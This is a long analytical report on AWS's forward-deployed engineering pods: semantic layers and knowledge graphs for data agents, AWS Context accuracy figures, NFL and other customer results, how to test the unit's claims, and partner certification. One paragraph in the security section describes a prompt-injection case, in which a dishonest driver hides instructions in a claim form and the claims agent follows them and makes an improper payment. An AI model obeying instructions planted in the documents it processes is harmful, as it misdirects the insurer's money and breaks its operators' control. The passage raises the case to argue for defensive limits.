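When a pod leaves, its engineers take their knowledge of the customer's business with them. AWS wants the customer to keep that knowledge in a form that agents can use. Amazon argues that code stays even if people move on, so the pod installs a semantic layer, software between the customer's data and its agents that records what the data mean. The layer publishes a knowledge graph, which the customer keeps.

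### Why access to the data is not enough

Suppose the car insurer asks an agent for its average claims cost per active customer. The insurer paid $120 million in claims last year. The finance department counts anyone with a policy in force today, which gives 400,000 customers. Marketing counts anyone who held a policy in the past 12 months, which gives 480,000. The agent answers $300 if it uses finance's table and $250 if it uses marketing's. Neither query produces an error, so two managers who ask on different days could set prices from different numbers without noticing.

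*AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a silent semantic error, in which the query runs but the result has the wrong business meaning. The paper found that a public set of retail tasks required 46 business concepts missing from the database's structure. Disputes like the insurer's are common. *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) gives the example of broadband companies whose billing and network departments disagree about the number of subscribers.

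More data won't necessarily help. AWS warns in a post on its database blog that models do worse when companies give them thousands of table descriptions at once, because the relevant ones get lost. The post includes no measurements. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't use decisions that nobody recorded.

### Building the layer

Amazon's announcement covers the process in two sentences. The blog post is much more detailed. One of its five authors works at the Generative AI Innovation Center, the new unit's predecessor, so pods may well follow a similar process.

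The software starts by connecting to the insurer's data sources and reading their catalogs, which list every table and column. It creates a node in the graph for each table and column, and adds a "contains" link from each table to its columns. The insurer's records stay in its databases.

Next, the software adds to this metadata (information about the data) by counting and sampling the values in each column. One column in the policy table might contain the codes IF, LP and CN, and another the words "In force", "Lapsed" and "Cancelled". An AI model proposes that the second column gives the meanings of the codes in the first, with reasons and a confidence score. According to AWS, this process typically finds 200 to 300 relationships per 1,000 columns.

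The model then drafts a business name, a definition and some synonyms for each column. To avoid duplicates, the software reuses an existing term if it has the same name or a very similar meaning. This works well for "region code" and "territory ID". But if finance and marketing both use the name "active customer" and define it differently, the software could attach both columns to a single term and hide the disagreement.

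Data stewards, the employees responsible for particular data, are supposed to catch such mistakes. In AWS's *Context intelligence for your data and AI agents at scale*, they review the proposed relationships, add definitions and promote the results to production. An insurer with 20,000 columns would have 4,000 to 6,000 relationships to review. At two minutes each, the review would take one steward 133 to 200 hours, so a pod with 45 days would probably limit itself to the tables its agent needs. A good steward would replace "active customer" with two terms, such as "insured customer" and "recent customer", and have the agent ask users which one they mean.

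Once the stewards approve the graph, the software publishes it as a numbered version. If a customer complains in June about a claim the agent refused in March, the insurer can check which definitions applied at the time. It can also go back to an earlier version if a change causes trouble.

Agents can then search the graph by meaning as well as by exact words, so a question about "customer churn" leads to a column named cancellation_rate. The agent receives the definition, the relevant tables and how to join them, and uses these to query the database. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a similar system that LinkedIn runs. The LinkedIn system also lists the assumptions behind each query, so a reader can notice if the agent has counted the wrong customers.

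### A small worked graph

The following graph is invented. Each row is one link between two things.

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Hill Bakery | holds | Policy 204 |
| Policy 204 | has the status | In force |
| Policy 204 | covers | Van A |
| Claim 9 | concerns | Van A |
| Maria Lopez | holds | Policy 310 |
| Policy 310 | has the status | Lapsed in May |
| Policy 310 | covers | Car B |
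| Claim 12 | concerns | Car B |
| Insured customer | means | A customer who holds a policy in force |
| In force | corresponds to | Code IF in the policy table |

The ontology consists of the general rules, for example that customers hold policies and policies cover vehicles. The knowledge graph adds the particular facts. In AWS's version, most nodes are tables, columns and business terms, like those in the last two rows. The agent fetches facts about Hill Bakery from the insurer's databases when it needs them.

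A manager asks which insured customers have made a claim this year. The agent follows the links from each claim to a vehicle, from the vehicle to a policy and from the policy to its holder, and keeps only policies in force:

`Claim → Vehicle → Policy (status: In force) → Customer`

The answer is Hill Bakery. If the manager had asked about recent customers, the agent would have returned Maria Lopez as well.

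An agent using the graph can still make the wrong decision when every row in the table is correct. Lopez damaged her car in April, when her policy was in force, so the insurer owes her the money. An agent that pays only "insured customers" would refuse her claim because her policy is no longer in force. The graph needs a separate rule that requires the agent to check the policy's status on the day of the damage.

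### The AWS products involved

AWS sells this technology as AWS Context. It released a preview in June 2026 and made the product generally available in early December (Lagonsin, 2026, *AWS launches context graph to help AI agents on data*). Customers can create and store a graph for free if their data are in supported AWS services. The free offer doesn't cover the agents that use the graph or the databases underneath it, so AWS can still charge for both.

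Two other AWS products connect to the graph, according to DBTA's *AWS Context Streamlines Intelligence for AI Agents*: Glue Data Catalog, which lists the data, and Lake Formation, which controls access to them. A companion tool, the Context Ontology Accelerator, looks for contradictions and passes them to human experts. For example, sales and accounting departments define "Net Revenue" differently, and Shimmin (2026) writes in *AWS and the End of the Naive Agent*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, that no algorithm can settle the dispute.

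At the launch, Brian Mitchell planned to use the semantic layer in "probably almost all" engagements, and ontologies where they made sense for the customer, Constellation Research reported. AWS Context was still in preview at the time, and the feature that lets customers bring in their own ontologies was still in preview in December. AWS has not published how many engagements have followed the plan.

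### Does it make agents more accurate?

Two early users of AWS Context have reported results. The Spanish bank BBVA tested it on loan processing, where the rules are spread across several systems and only a few specialists know them. BBVA's agents answered 54% of questions correctly from raw data, 89% with AWS Context, and up to 97% after staff corrected mistakes. "In banking, a confident wrong number is worse than no number at all," Gregorio Blanco of BBVA said, according to Lagonsin. The manufacturer 3M said accuracy on its most important questions had doubled, so it started at 50% or below. Neither company's statement gives the number of questions. If BBVA measured the 97% on questions its staff had already corrected, the figure partly reflects the system's ability to store corrections.

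AWS has also published figures for the graph that Amazon uses internally. Lagonsin reports that agents using it found the right dashboard 40% more often, and Shimmin reports a 29-point rise in retrieval accuracy, which Futurum had not verified. These figures almost certainly come from different tests, since a 29-point rise would be a 40% improvement only if accuracy ended at about 100%.

In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested three AI models on 100 questions about a sample retail database. Each model answered the questions once with only the database's structure, and once with an added document that explained the measures and how to interpret ambiguous words. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells semantic layers. They also summarise a 2026 test on insurance data by dbt Labs, which also sells them.

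The AgentOnto paper tests its own system on public data about national development and air quality. The system builds an ontology from databases, documents and worked examples, and checks each plan against it before running a query. The paper compares the system with other methods, not with a model alone.

| Test | Correct answers without the layer | Correct answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev, three models | 45.5–50.5% | 67.7–68.7% |
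| dbt Labs, GPT-5.3-Codex | 84.1% | 100% |
| dbt Labs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| AgentOnto | 55.0% (best rival method) | 87.5% |
| BBVA, AWS Context | 54% | 89%, then up to 97% |

All of these results show large gains, but everyone who ran a test had built, sold or adopted what they were testing. The percentages also aren't comparable across rows, because the questions differ. Rumiantsau and Fokeev gave each model a single attempt, whereas a working agent can inspect a strange result and try again, so a system built today would probably score higher than their 68%.

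The result is also awkward for AWS, because the document that added 17 to 23 percentage points was only four kilobytes of ordinary text, a page or two, with no graph. The experiment is good evidence for writing definitions down, but not for storing them in a graph. A graph becomes more useful when a company has thousands of definitions, needs to control who sees what, or has agents that must follow links across several systems.

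An insurer might also get much of the benefit cheaply by cleaning up its tables. In the dbt Labs test, models scored 84% and 90% without a semantic layer, on data that engineers had already tidied and reorganised. An ontology alone isn't enough, since the methods that AgentOnto beat all scored 55% or lower, including some with fixed ontologies.

AWS's plan to let AI draft the definitions has some support. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a 2025 system, AskData, that wrote its own descriptions from a database's contents and past queries. It topped the leaderboard for BIRD, a widely used test of answering questions from databases, with 82% correct. But BIRD has a single correct answer for each question, while the insurer has two reasonable definitions of "active customer".

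A semantic layer can also make the remaining mistakes less harmful. In the dbt Labs test, models with the layer usually failed by refusing to answer, which delays an employee by a few minutes. Models without it gave confident wrong numbers, which can go unnoticed for months. *GROUND* (2026), another study of company data, shows a simple way to encourage refusals. Its definition file lists "customer lifetime value" as undefined and includes an instruction not to invent a formula.

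### Where the graph goes wrong

Definitions go out of date. Suppose the insurer decides to keep customers covered for 14 days after a missed payment. AWS's software can update the graph when somebody adds a column, but this decision doesn't add or change one. Unless a person edits the definition of "in force", agents will keep refusing claims that the insurer should pay.

The edit can also cause new errors. A longer period of cover is right for deciding claims, but the finance department may not want to count customers with unpaid bills. To catch such errors, AgentOnto runs two sets of tests on every proposed change. One checks that the change fixes the problem, and the other checks that correct answers stay the same. If either fails, the system keeps the old version. The insurer could do the same with a few hundred saved questions, but somebody would have to maintain them after the pod left.

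Departments may also refuse to agree, sometimes for good reasons. A marketing manager whose bonus depends on the number of active customers will not readily accept a definition that removes 80,000 of them. Publishing two terms avoids the argument, but the board still has to choose one for the annual report. A pod can point out the conflict but has no authority to settle it.

The most serious weakness is that every agent shares the graph's errors. Suppose a steward approves an entry that wrongly treats suspended policies as in force. The claims agent then pays claims it should refuse, the renewals agent writes to the wrong people, and the finance agent overstates the number of customers. The error may also be harder to notice because the three agents agree. Without a shared graph, they might have given different answers, and somebody might have asked why. The advantage of sharing is that one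 correction fixes all three agents, though it doesn't recover money already paid out.

Learning from use adds to this risk. TechTarget reports that the graph behind AWS Context uses patterns in how people work to make its responses more relevant. If employees keep accepting a plausible wrong answer, the software could treat it as a good one. In its blog post, AWS proposes verifying what the software learns before agents can rely on it. The insurer should insist on this check for any rule that affects payments.

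### What the security promises cover

Amazon promises to isolate customers from one another in hardware, encrypt data end to end, and keep it within the customer's governance framework. These safeguards address different risks, but none ensures that an agent's decisions are safe.

Cloud companies run many customers' software on shared machines. Hardware-based isolation uses the machine's own chips to keep one customer's programs from reading another's memory, and can also keep out the staff who run the cloud. *AWS builds out AI strategy with data management, context and on-prem Anthropic* (Albertson, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying in December that "not even Amazon employees can access your data". This can't apply to a pod in the same way, because its members are Amazon employees who need access to the insurer's claims, or at least realistic copies, to build and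 test the agent. The insurer has to limit their accounts and close them when the engagement ends.

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key, which protects it if a disk is stolen or a message is intercepted. Strictly speaking, end-to-end encryption means that only the sender and the recipient can read the content. But an AI model can't assess a claim it can't read, so the system has to decrypt the text first. Encryption also doesn't stop a person or an agent with valid access from misusing the data.

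The promise about the governance framework is the vaguest, because a framework is a set of rules, not a place. If the insurer's rules allow an AI model in another country to process its claims, the data can leave the country without leaving the framework. A customer with legal limits on where it keeps data should get the locations and the model providers in writing.

AWS Context partly supports this promise. Agents inherit the permissions of the person they represent, and the system traces each answer to its source. TechTarget adds that customers can see what an agent accessed and on whose authority. This works well when an employee asks a question. But a claims agent that runs all night doesn't represent a particular person, so the insurer has to create a role for it. Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on a role with too much access.

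None of these measures would stop a dishonest driver from hiding instructions to the agent in a claim form. If the agent followed them and made an improper payment, its access would be valid, its messages encrypted and the record accurate. The insurer would still need to limit what the agent can do. It should also protect the graph itself, since a thief who copied it would have a map of the company's data and possibly its rules for spotting fraud.

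### AWS's graph and Palantir's Ontology

Palantir's Ontology also describes things and their links, but it adds "kinetic" elements that AWS Context mostly lacks. These include actions, functions and security rules, according to a description quoted in Streamkap's *just semantics*. For the insurer, a claim in Palantir's system could include an "approve payment" action, with rules for when it can be used and by whom.

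AWS Context mainly helps agents find and interpret data. A pod would build the payment action separately, in the agent's code and in the software that checks its permissions. This lets the customer replace one part without changing the others, but the parts' rules can become inconsistent. If the graph defines a small claim as one under $400 and the payment software allows the agent to pay up to $500, the agent could pay a claim that the insurer's definition reserves for a person. Palantir's design makes this mismatch less likely because it keeps the definition and the action in the same system, although an engineer could still enter the two numbers separately.

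The starting points differ too. AWS's blog post recommends starting from the existing databases and letting AI infer most of the structure, because workshops with experts can take months or years and produce a model that doesn't match the data. This approach suits a 45-day engagement, but old databases preserve old ways of working. If the insurer's software was built when every policy covered one car, the inferred graph may have no good way to represent a bakery with 40 vans. Somebody who knows the business has to add one, as Palantir's engineers did by studying how customers worked.

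### Could the graph move to another cloud?

Shimmin considers the graph unusually portable because AWS Context exports it in Apache Iceberg, an open format for large tables that many companies' software can read. He says this lets customers keep full ownership of the graph, and advises them to demand the same of every supplier.

The insurer couldn't run the graph elsewhere without more work, though. DBTA reports that AWS publishes "key elements" of the layer in Iceberg, which may not be everything. Iceberg also stores only rows and columns, not the software that searches them, follows the links or applies permissions. Many entries would point to databases on AWS. If the insurer moved its policy table to Google's cloud, engineers would have to redirect every link to it and rebuild the access rules.

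Standards designed to capture meaning would help more. RDF and OWL are long-established formats for graphs and ontologies, and AWS's graph database, Neptune, can load an OWL ontology as it is, according to another post on the AWS database blog. Other graph databases can read these formats too, so the insurer's ontology would be easier to move if the pod wrote it in OWL. A newer effort, the Open Semantic Interchange, published a specification in January 2026 for exchanging business definitions between suppliers, but it will help only if both the old and new suppliers support it.

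The definitions that people argued over and approved are probably the most expensive part of the graph and the easiest to move, since they are mostly text. The connections and permissions are harder to move, which gives the customer another reason to stay with AWS. Before the pod leaves, the insurer could export its graph, load it into another company's database and ask which insured customers have made a claim this year. If the answer differs from the one on AWS, the pod still has time to find out what is missing.

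## What the first customers got

When Amazon launched the unit, it named six customers already working with its engineers: the NFL, the NBA, Southwest Airlines, Cox Automotive, Ricoh and the Allen Institute. Only the NFL's two projects are publicly known in much detail, and both went live before the unit existed.

In Amazon's announcement, Gary Brantley, the NFL's chief information officer, credited AWS FDE with helping to put two products for fans, NFL Fantasy AI and NFL IQ, into production "in just weeks". Both products came out before AWS announced the unit at the end of June 2026, Fantasy AI in the 2025 season and NFL IQ in March 2026. The credit is partly fair because AWS moved the staff of its Generative AI Innovation Center into the unit, but the products are evidence of the center's work rather than the new unit's.

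### NFL Fantasy AI

In fantasy football, people pick real players for an imaginary team and score points based on how those players perform in real games. Fantasy AI answers questions such as which player to start this week or how an injury changes a player's value. According to the NFL's launch notice, only NFL+ Premium subscribers can use it.

Two of the center's engineers, Michael Butler and Henry Wang, explained how they built it in a talk at AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2025. Mike Band, who manages research at the NFL's Next Gen Stats group, spoke with them. Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of the talk as *AWS re:Invent 2025 -NFL Fantasy AI*. Band's group had only an idea in June 2025, with no design or requirements and two months until the season, but the team finished in eight weeks.

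Much of the engineers' work was teaching the agent what the NFL's data meant. Next Gen Stats has hundreds of data fields, and a name like "snaps" can mean a count of plays or a player's share of them. The engineers asked NFL analysts which statistics they use for which questions, and why. To produce a short dictionary, they then showed an AI model only the field names, asked how it would use them, had a larger model assess the answers, and repeated the process. The agent receives only the entries it needs for each question, which cut its initial token use by 70%. The dictionary was a much simpler version of the semantic layer that pods now install. Butler said there was no time for anything more elaborate.

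The engineers also made mistakes. They first wrote a separate tool for each kind of question they expected, and the agent made dozens of calls that each returned little data. They replaced these tools with fewer, broader ones. In testing, the agent used 1.3 million tokens to answer a simple question about the best wide receiver to pick up for week 10. The answer was good, but the agent had collected data on every wide receiver in the league because the engineers had told it to be thorough. They then limited how much data it could fetch.

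To prepare for busy Sundays, they added software that sends a question to a second AI model when the main one is overloaded. Butler reported that this cut capacity errors by 90%. Keeping the largest recent results in a cache doubled the number of questions the system could handle and reduced costs by 45%.

An NFL team new to agents might have taken months to find these problems, so the embedded engineers probably saved time. But the project provides little evidence about AI-DLC, AWS's current method, because Wang described people planning the work and using AI coding assistants to learn unfamiliar tools and write tests.

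Fans asked about 10,000 questions in the first month. Answers began to arrive within five seconds, and 95% were complete within 30 seconds. The NFL's analysts approved 90% of the answers in testing. Band said this meant an expert would say the advice "passes the smell test".

This is a fairly low standard, and the people who set it were helping to build the product. The speakers reported no stricter test, though one would have been easy because each player's points are known by Tuesday. The NFL could count how often the assistant picked the better of two players and compare that with how often the league's own analysts did.

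Band also said there had been no incidents in the first 10,000 questions. He was counting problems with security and forbidden subjects such as betting, not bad advice. If the 90% approval rate held after launch, about 1,000 of those answers would have failed the analysts' test. Zero incidents in 10,000 questions suggests a true incident rate below about 3 in 10,000, provided every incident would have shown up in the logs. Users had no way to give feedback in the first version, so some problems may have gone unnoticed.

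The NFL found a second use for the assistant, drafting the short statistical notes that its analysts write for fans and broadcasters. Band said this raised the team's output tenfold, but he presented it partly as a plan and showed only one example. He still wanted people to write the notes, because the assistant might lack context, such as a team having just fired its defensive coordinator.

### NFL IQ and the dashboards before it

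NFL IQ is for the months without games. Fans can look up what each team needs, follow players who change teams, and compare college players before the annual draft, in which teams take turns choosing them. They can also ask an AI assistant which player would suit a team best if another team has already taken its first choice.

It is much less clear what AWS's engineers contributed to this product. In its launch notice, the NFL (2026) credited its own Next Gen Stats team with building NFL IQ on Amazon Quick, AWS's AI work assistant and business analysis software. AWS's *How NFL Next Gen Stats Built the NFL IQ AI Assistant* also describes decisions by NFL staff, who added data sources one at a time to check that each improved the answers. Ari Entin, who works in sports marketing at AWS, told SiliconANGLE (2026) about "building NFL IQ with the Next Gen Stats team", so AWS did take part, but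 he could have meant that it provided engineers, software or advice.

Brantley said that engagement from fans and broadcasters was "measurable from day one", but he gave no figures. The only large audience figure is for two earlier products, Combine IQ and Draft IQ, which AWS says had more than 1.14 million visitors. Combine IQ displays results from the athletic tests that college players take before the draft. According to an AWS case study, the NFL worked with AWS to turn the league's internal statistical models into this live dashboard. Band told CIO Dive that he had led most of the work and that the project was relatively easy for the NFL's engineers.

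The NFL's own staff could therefore do most of the work on a public dashboard fairly easily. This suggests the NFL was an unusually capable customer, with structured data and analysts who knew AWS's tools. A car insurer with a 20-year-old policy system would probably need longer than the eight weeks that Fantasy AI took.

### The other five customers

Cox Automotive, which owns Autotrader and Kelley Blue Book, had considered more than 57 ideas for AI agents by December 2025 and put 20 of them into full production. Kell (2025), in *Amazon’s AWS launched a gen AI innovation lab for customers*, reported these figures, which also predate the unit. About 35% of the ideas reached production, but some may never have been piloted, so this rate isn't comparable with the failure rates that surveys report for pilots. It is also unclear how many of the 20 involved AWS. Marianne McPeak-Johnson, Cox's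 chief product officer, had more than 500 data scientists and had assigned a smaller group to speed up work on agents.

AWS's part is clearer in a workshop that summer, where about 100 employees of the two companies split into six teams to explore new agent tools. By December, all six resulting concepts were in pilots with Cox's customers. That is a good record for a workshop, though AWS FDE is supposed to get customers past the pilot stage.

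Falconer (2026), in *Southwest Airlines partners with AWS to accelerate cloud and AI-driven transformation*, reported on June 17 that Southwest had chosen AWS as its preferred cloud provider. The airline aims to move its technology fully to the cloud by 2028, and is using AWS's coding tool Kiro and AI agents to modernise old software. A pod could handle only a small part of a programme that size, and Amazon's announcement doesn't specify which part.

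For the NBA, Ricoh and the Allen Institute, the announcement doesn't say what the engineers built, how long it took or what anybody measured.

### The older results that Amazon cites

Amazon supported the launch with results for three other companies, all from the Innovation Center.

| Customer | Amazon's claim in June 2026 | Published measurement | Starting point | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | Worked to reduce service disruptions across 23 million connected vehicles | 85% of causes correctly identified in testing | Diagnosis took hours | March 2025 |
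| Jabil | Built an assistant for the factory floor | First version built in one week, with no figure for time saved afterwards | None | Probably late 2024 |
| Lyft | Resolved driver support issues 87% faster | Average resolution time down 87% | No figure in minutes | February 2025 |

*Innovating at speed*, by Wildgruber, Kohl and colleagues, describes an agent that looks for the cause when something fails in the cloud system serving BMW's connected vehicles. The size of that fleet, 23 million vehicles, makes the result sound bigger than it is. AWS News' *Innovating at speed* (2025), a summary of the same post, adds that the agent examines logs, performance data and recent infrastructure changes. AWS reported that the agent cut diagnosis from hours to minutes, according to PYMNTS's *BMW’s AI Runs 16 Billion Daily Requests and 600 Use Cases*.

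If a fault takes two hours to diagnose and one hour to repair, an agent that finds the cause in five minutes would cut the outage from 180 minutes to 65. Drivers would notice the improvement, but BMW would have as many outages as before. In the 15% of cases where the agent is wrong, engineers could lose time on the wrong repair.

Jabil's assistant gives factory workers access to more than 1,700 policies, specifications and troubleshooting documents. AWS says in its case study that the assistant "significantly" reduced troubleshooting time. The figures at the top of that case study, including a 74% cut in data processing times, come from other Jabil projects. The date in the table is approximate and based on ZenML's summary of a joint presentation by Jabil and AWS.

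Lyft's result is the best of the three, but it is also old. Reuters' *Ride-hailing platform Lyft ties up with Anthropic for AI-powered customer care* (2025) included the 87% figure almost 17 months before AWS announced the unit. Lyft (2025) repeated it that December and added that the assistant resolved more than half of requests in under three minutes. Drivers' use of the assistant grew by 70% that year.

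It is unclear which requests the 87% covers. Anthropic, whose model runs the assistant, says that complex cases go to human specialists, which could distort the comparison if the figure counts only requests the assistant resolved. Suppose that, before the assistant, 80 easy requests took ten minutes each and 20 hard ones took 110 minutes each, for an average of 30. The assistant now resolves the easy ones in four minutes and passes the hard ones to specialists, who still take 110. Four minutes is 87% less than 30, but the easy requests became only 60% faster, and the average for all 100 fell by just 16%. Nothing suggests that Lyft calculated its figure this way, but it hasn't published enough to rule it out.

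These results are reasonable evidence that the center's engineers could build useful systems, but they aren't a test of the new unit. They predate it by more than a year, and Amazon chose them from what it says were thousands of customer solutions. The tasks were also fairly narrow, whereas Francessca Vasquez wants the new pods to take on whole workflows.

AWS's most useful older figure is a success rate, because it accounts for failures as well as successes. AWS told Kell that more than 65% of the center's 2025 projects had gone into production, which Sri Elaprolu, the center's director, defined as being live and producing value for the customer. But AWS didn't say how many projects it had counted. The center also began each project with a workshop to agree on the problem, so some weak ideas may have dropped out before AWS started counting, which would have raised the rate. Customers' choice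 of projects could have lowered it. Jing Xi of GoDaddy, which sells website addresses, told Kell that her company usually brings the center its riskier projects.

### Robots and other machines

Alla Simoneau's team works on physical AI, which controls robots and other machines. In an interview at re:Invent on December 2, 2026, with theCUBE, a paid media partner of the conference, she said her engineers work in the laboratories of start-ups and large companies. They try to make data, AI models and hardware work as one system.

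Stevens reports that small models on the machine make immediate decisions, while data from unusual cases goes to the cloud to retrain the model. A warehouse robot with a person in its path can't wait for a reply from a data center, so it has to stop on its own. If it encounters a new kind of package, it can send images to the cloud, where engineers can use them to train a better version.

Simoneau gave the usual 45 days, but her goal for that period was to turn the customer's system into "something that can move into the real world". This is more modest than having it in production, and probably wise. Suppose a robot meets a certain dangerous situation once every 1,000 hours on average. In 45 days of testing at eight hours a day, it has only about a 30% chance of meeting that situation even once. Testing ten robots would raise the chance to 97%, and a simulation could create the situation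 on purpose, but a customer would need to plan for either.

She named no customer and gave no results. Taimur Rashid's August interview with CRN and Julia Chen's November comments to Haranas contained no customer results either. BBVA and 3M reported results from using AWS Context, but customers can use that product without a pod.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start from a list of every engagement AWS has begun, including any it abandoned. Suppose 40 pods start work, 30 get a system into production, and 18 of those systems are still in use six months later. AWS could truthfully announce 30 launches or publish three excellent case studies. But a company deciding whether to hire a pod would want to know that only 18 of the 40 engagements, or 45%, produced a system still in use after six months.

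"In use" also has to mean that the system does a worthwhile amount of work. Elaprolu warned that a company can put a system into production and still lose its whole expected return if employees or customers don't adopt it. The new unit is too young for a complete six-month figure. A 45-day engagement that began on June 30 would have ended on August 14, and the six months after that end in mid-February 2027. AWS could already publish the figure for the Innovation Center's 2025 projects as a benchmark for the new unit.

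The cost should include the fee, the customer's cloud bill and its employees' time, as well as any AWS credits and free work, which later customers may not get. The only public clue is the center's budget. Amazon committed $100 million in 2023 and doubled its investment two years later, and the center had worked with well over 1,000 customers by December 2025. That is less than $200,000 per customer, not counting anything the customers paid.

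The hardest part is finding out what would have happened without the engineers. AWS chooses customers that are ready for production, and many of them would succeed anyway. If more suitable customers apply than AWS has pods for, it could choose at random who goes first and compare the two groups six months later. Suppose 65% of the customers with a pod would have a working system by then, against 45% of those without. AWS would need about 95 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A unit of 300 engineers could serve that many in two rounds of 45 days. The customers without a pod would have to keep building in the meantime, because if they just waited their turn, the comparison would overstate the engineers' effect.

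| What the test needs | Published for the new unit | Nearest older figure |
|---|---|---|
| All engagements counted | No, only names of customers | Over 65% of 2025 projects in production, with no total |
| Share still in use after six months | No | None, though Lyft reported growing use by drivers |
| Full cost | No | The center's budget |
| Comparison with customers who built alone | No | None |

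### Speed as the measure of success

Vasquez has good reasons to measure the unit's success by speed. Dotson says customers came to AWS wanting to shorten timelines of two and three years, and a company can measure speed long before it can measure any effect on profit. Fantasy AI also had a deadline, because an assistant delivered in January would have missed the season.

The Fantasy AI team met its deadline partly by leaving out saved conversations and personal preferences, and by installing the second AI model knowing that someone would have to remove it later. Those choices were sensible for football advice, but an insurer in the same hurry might leave out the process for customers to appeal a refused claim.

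Speed is also a poor way to tell whether the new unit improves on the old center. Jabil had a first version of its assistant after one week and the NFL had Fantasy AI after eight, so the 45 to 90 days that Chen expects would not be an improvement. The new projects may well be bigger, but no one can take that into account unless AWS publishes their size.

A target date can also encourage a pod to add an agent to an existing process without changing the process, which Julia White, AWS's marketing chief, advises against. Measuring the time until a system meets its agreed target, rather than the time until launch, would remove much of this incentive.

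Suppose two insurers both want AI agents to settle 40% of their small claims. The first has an agent in production after 45 days, but it never settles more than 5%. The second redesigns its claims process, launches after 90 days and settles 40% from the start. The first insurer launches in half the time, but one year after both projects begin, its agent has settled at most 16 days' worth of small claims, compared with 110 days' worth for the second.

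## Delivery by partner firms

Even with 3,000 engineers, AWS could run only 500 to 600 pods at a time. It plans to reach more customers through AWS Partners, outside consulting and technology firms that sell and deliver work on its cloud. Millward puts their number at more than 140,000. Paris writes in *Say Hello to 247 New AWS Competency, Service Delivery, Service Ready* that they come from over 200 countries and that 70% have their headquarters outside the United States.

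A car insurer that wants to move its policy records to AWS will often hire a partner to plan the move, rewrite old software and run the new systems afterwards. AWS earns money from the cloud services and the partner from the labour, which can be worth far more. *Powering Next-Level Partner Success* (Bains, 2025) advised partners on reaching a "revenue multiplier" of $7.13, or roughly $7.13 of their own sales for every dollar a customer spends on AWS. Although this is a target rather than an average, it shows how much revenue partners could lose. Getting an AI agent into production is the kind of work they sell, and the team that does it is well placed to win the next project.

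### From mixed pods to a certification

At the launch in June, Francessca Vasquez told Channel Dive that AWS was "setting the table" with its partners. She said most customers already had a partner and would want a pod that mixed the partner's staff with AWS engineers. AWS-only and mixed pods were the norm. She could "envision" customers wanting an outside firm to lead, but added, "I don't think we're fully there yet."

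By late July, AWS had launched a partner-led version. Pinapala describes dedicated teams inside leading consulting partners, with engineers who hold AWS credentials. Four weeks is little time to set up such a programme, so AWS was probably already preparing it when Vasquez gave her cautious answer.

The credentials for individual engineers followed in October. In *AWS’ $1B FDE Push* (Haranas, 2026), AWS describes three training pathways. Ground covers company data and ontologies; Orchestrate covers agents, their tools and how they recover from failures; and Prove covers testing, security and human control. Each has two levels, Validated and Advanced. Engineers earn the credentials by completing practical work in a test environment AWS supplies, so finishing a course or passing a multiple-choice test isn't enough. Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's partner business, said the training should keep firms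 from pursuing "the same old business model" under a new name. She also said demand for these engineers exceeded supply.

At least one partner, Intuitive.AI, had already started. Its chief executive, Jay Modh, told Haranas that the company had deployed about 42 forward-deployed engineers in one month, on projects for some of America's 100 largest companies. That is enough to staff seven or eight pods. AWS was just introducing the credentials, so most of those engineers probably started without one.

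In late November, AWS added a certification for whole firms, the Forward Deployed Engineering Competency, at its re:Invent conference.

### What a firm has to prove

A competency is AWS's confirmation that a partner can do a particular type of work. The requirements for this one come from Haranas.

| Requirement | What it should tell a customer |
|---|---|
| Advanced or Premier tier, the two highest for services firms | The partner has an established AWS business |
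| Existing AI and Data competencies | AWS has already reviewed its work in both fields |
| A dedicated practice with AWS-credentialed engineers | Its staff have passed the practical tests |
| Proven engagements with AWS customers | It has done this before |
| A repeatable way of delivering projects | Each project builds on the last |

Joshua Bushman of World Wide Technology (WWT) said that the competency "unlocks funding mechanisms" and that AWS would bring certified firms into opportunities it leads. AWS has not published how much funding a firm can expect.

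Few partners can apply, because applicants must already hold the AI Competency, among other prerequisites. About 60 partners held it soon after its launch in 2025, including Accenture, Capgemini, PwC and Caylent, according to CRN's *AWS Launches ‘Important’ Agentic AI Competency To Elevate Partners*. That was fewer than one in 2,000 of AWS's partners, though the number of holders has probably grown since.

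Randall Hunt, Caylent's chief technology officer, told CRN that outside reviewers had checked evidence of his firm's work before AWS granted it the AI Competency. AWS uses an automated review for the new competency, which Julia Chen said cuts processing time by 70%. Software can confirm that engineers hold the right credentials and that a firm has a set of tests, but it will have more trouble establishing whether a customer's staff could run the system after the partner left. Interviewing two or three former customers would take longer but would answer that question.

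AWS says in *Partner solutions* that it holds certified partners to the same standard as its own teams, but it has not published how often its own teams meet that standard. For the older AI Competency, AWS reported that customers of certified partners put systems into production 25% faster. Certified firms may also attract better-prepared customers, so certification may not explain all of the difference.

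It isn't clear which firms have the new competency. Neither Haranas nor AWS's launch summary names any, although the summary refers to "Competency Partners" in the plural. WWT said only that it would apply. Caylent, Slalom and Quantiphi are plausible early holders, since they had worked with the Generative AI Innovation Center and Vasquez described them as on board in June. A customer should still ask to see the certification.

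### The delivery harness

Chen expects every partner-led engagement to produce a delivery harness, a set of tools the partner can reuse with its next customer. The table gives invented examples for a partner that specialises in car insurance.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain ontology | Describes the things an industry deals with and how they relate | One policy may cover many vehicles |
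| Evaluation framework | Tests whether agents make the right decisions | 500 made-up claims with known answers, including two for the same bumper |
| Connectors (MCP servers) | Give agents access to tools and data | Look up a policy or request a payment in widely used insurance software |
| Agent operating tools | Monitor agents and stop them if necessary | An alarm when payments suddenly double |
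| Context graph | Links the information an agent needs for a decision | A template connecting each claim to its policy, vehicle and earlier repairs |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Without it, a partner might have to write a separate connection for each combination of agent and insurance system. Chen also expects partners to build agents that help their own staff, such as one that proposes design decisions while engineers work.

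At the second insurer, the partner would still have to connect the databases and learn the company's rules. But it could reuse the tests and most of the connectors, and it would already know to ask about policies with 40 vans. It would save much less if its next customer were a hospital, so the harness is more useful to firms that specialise.

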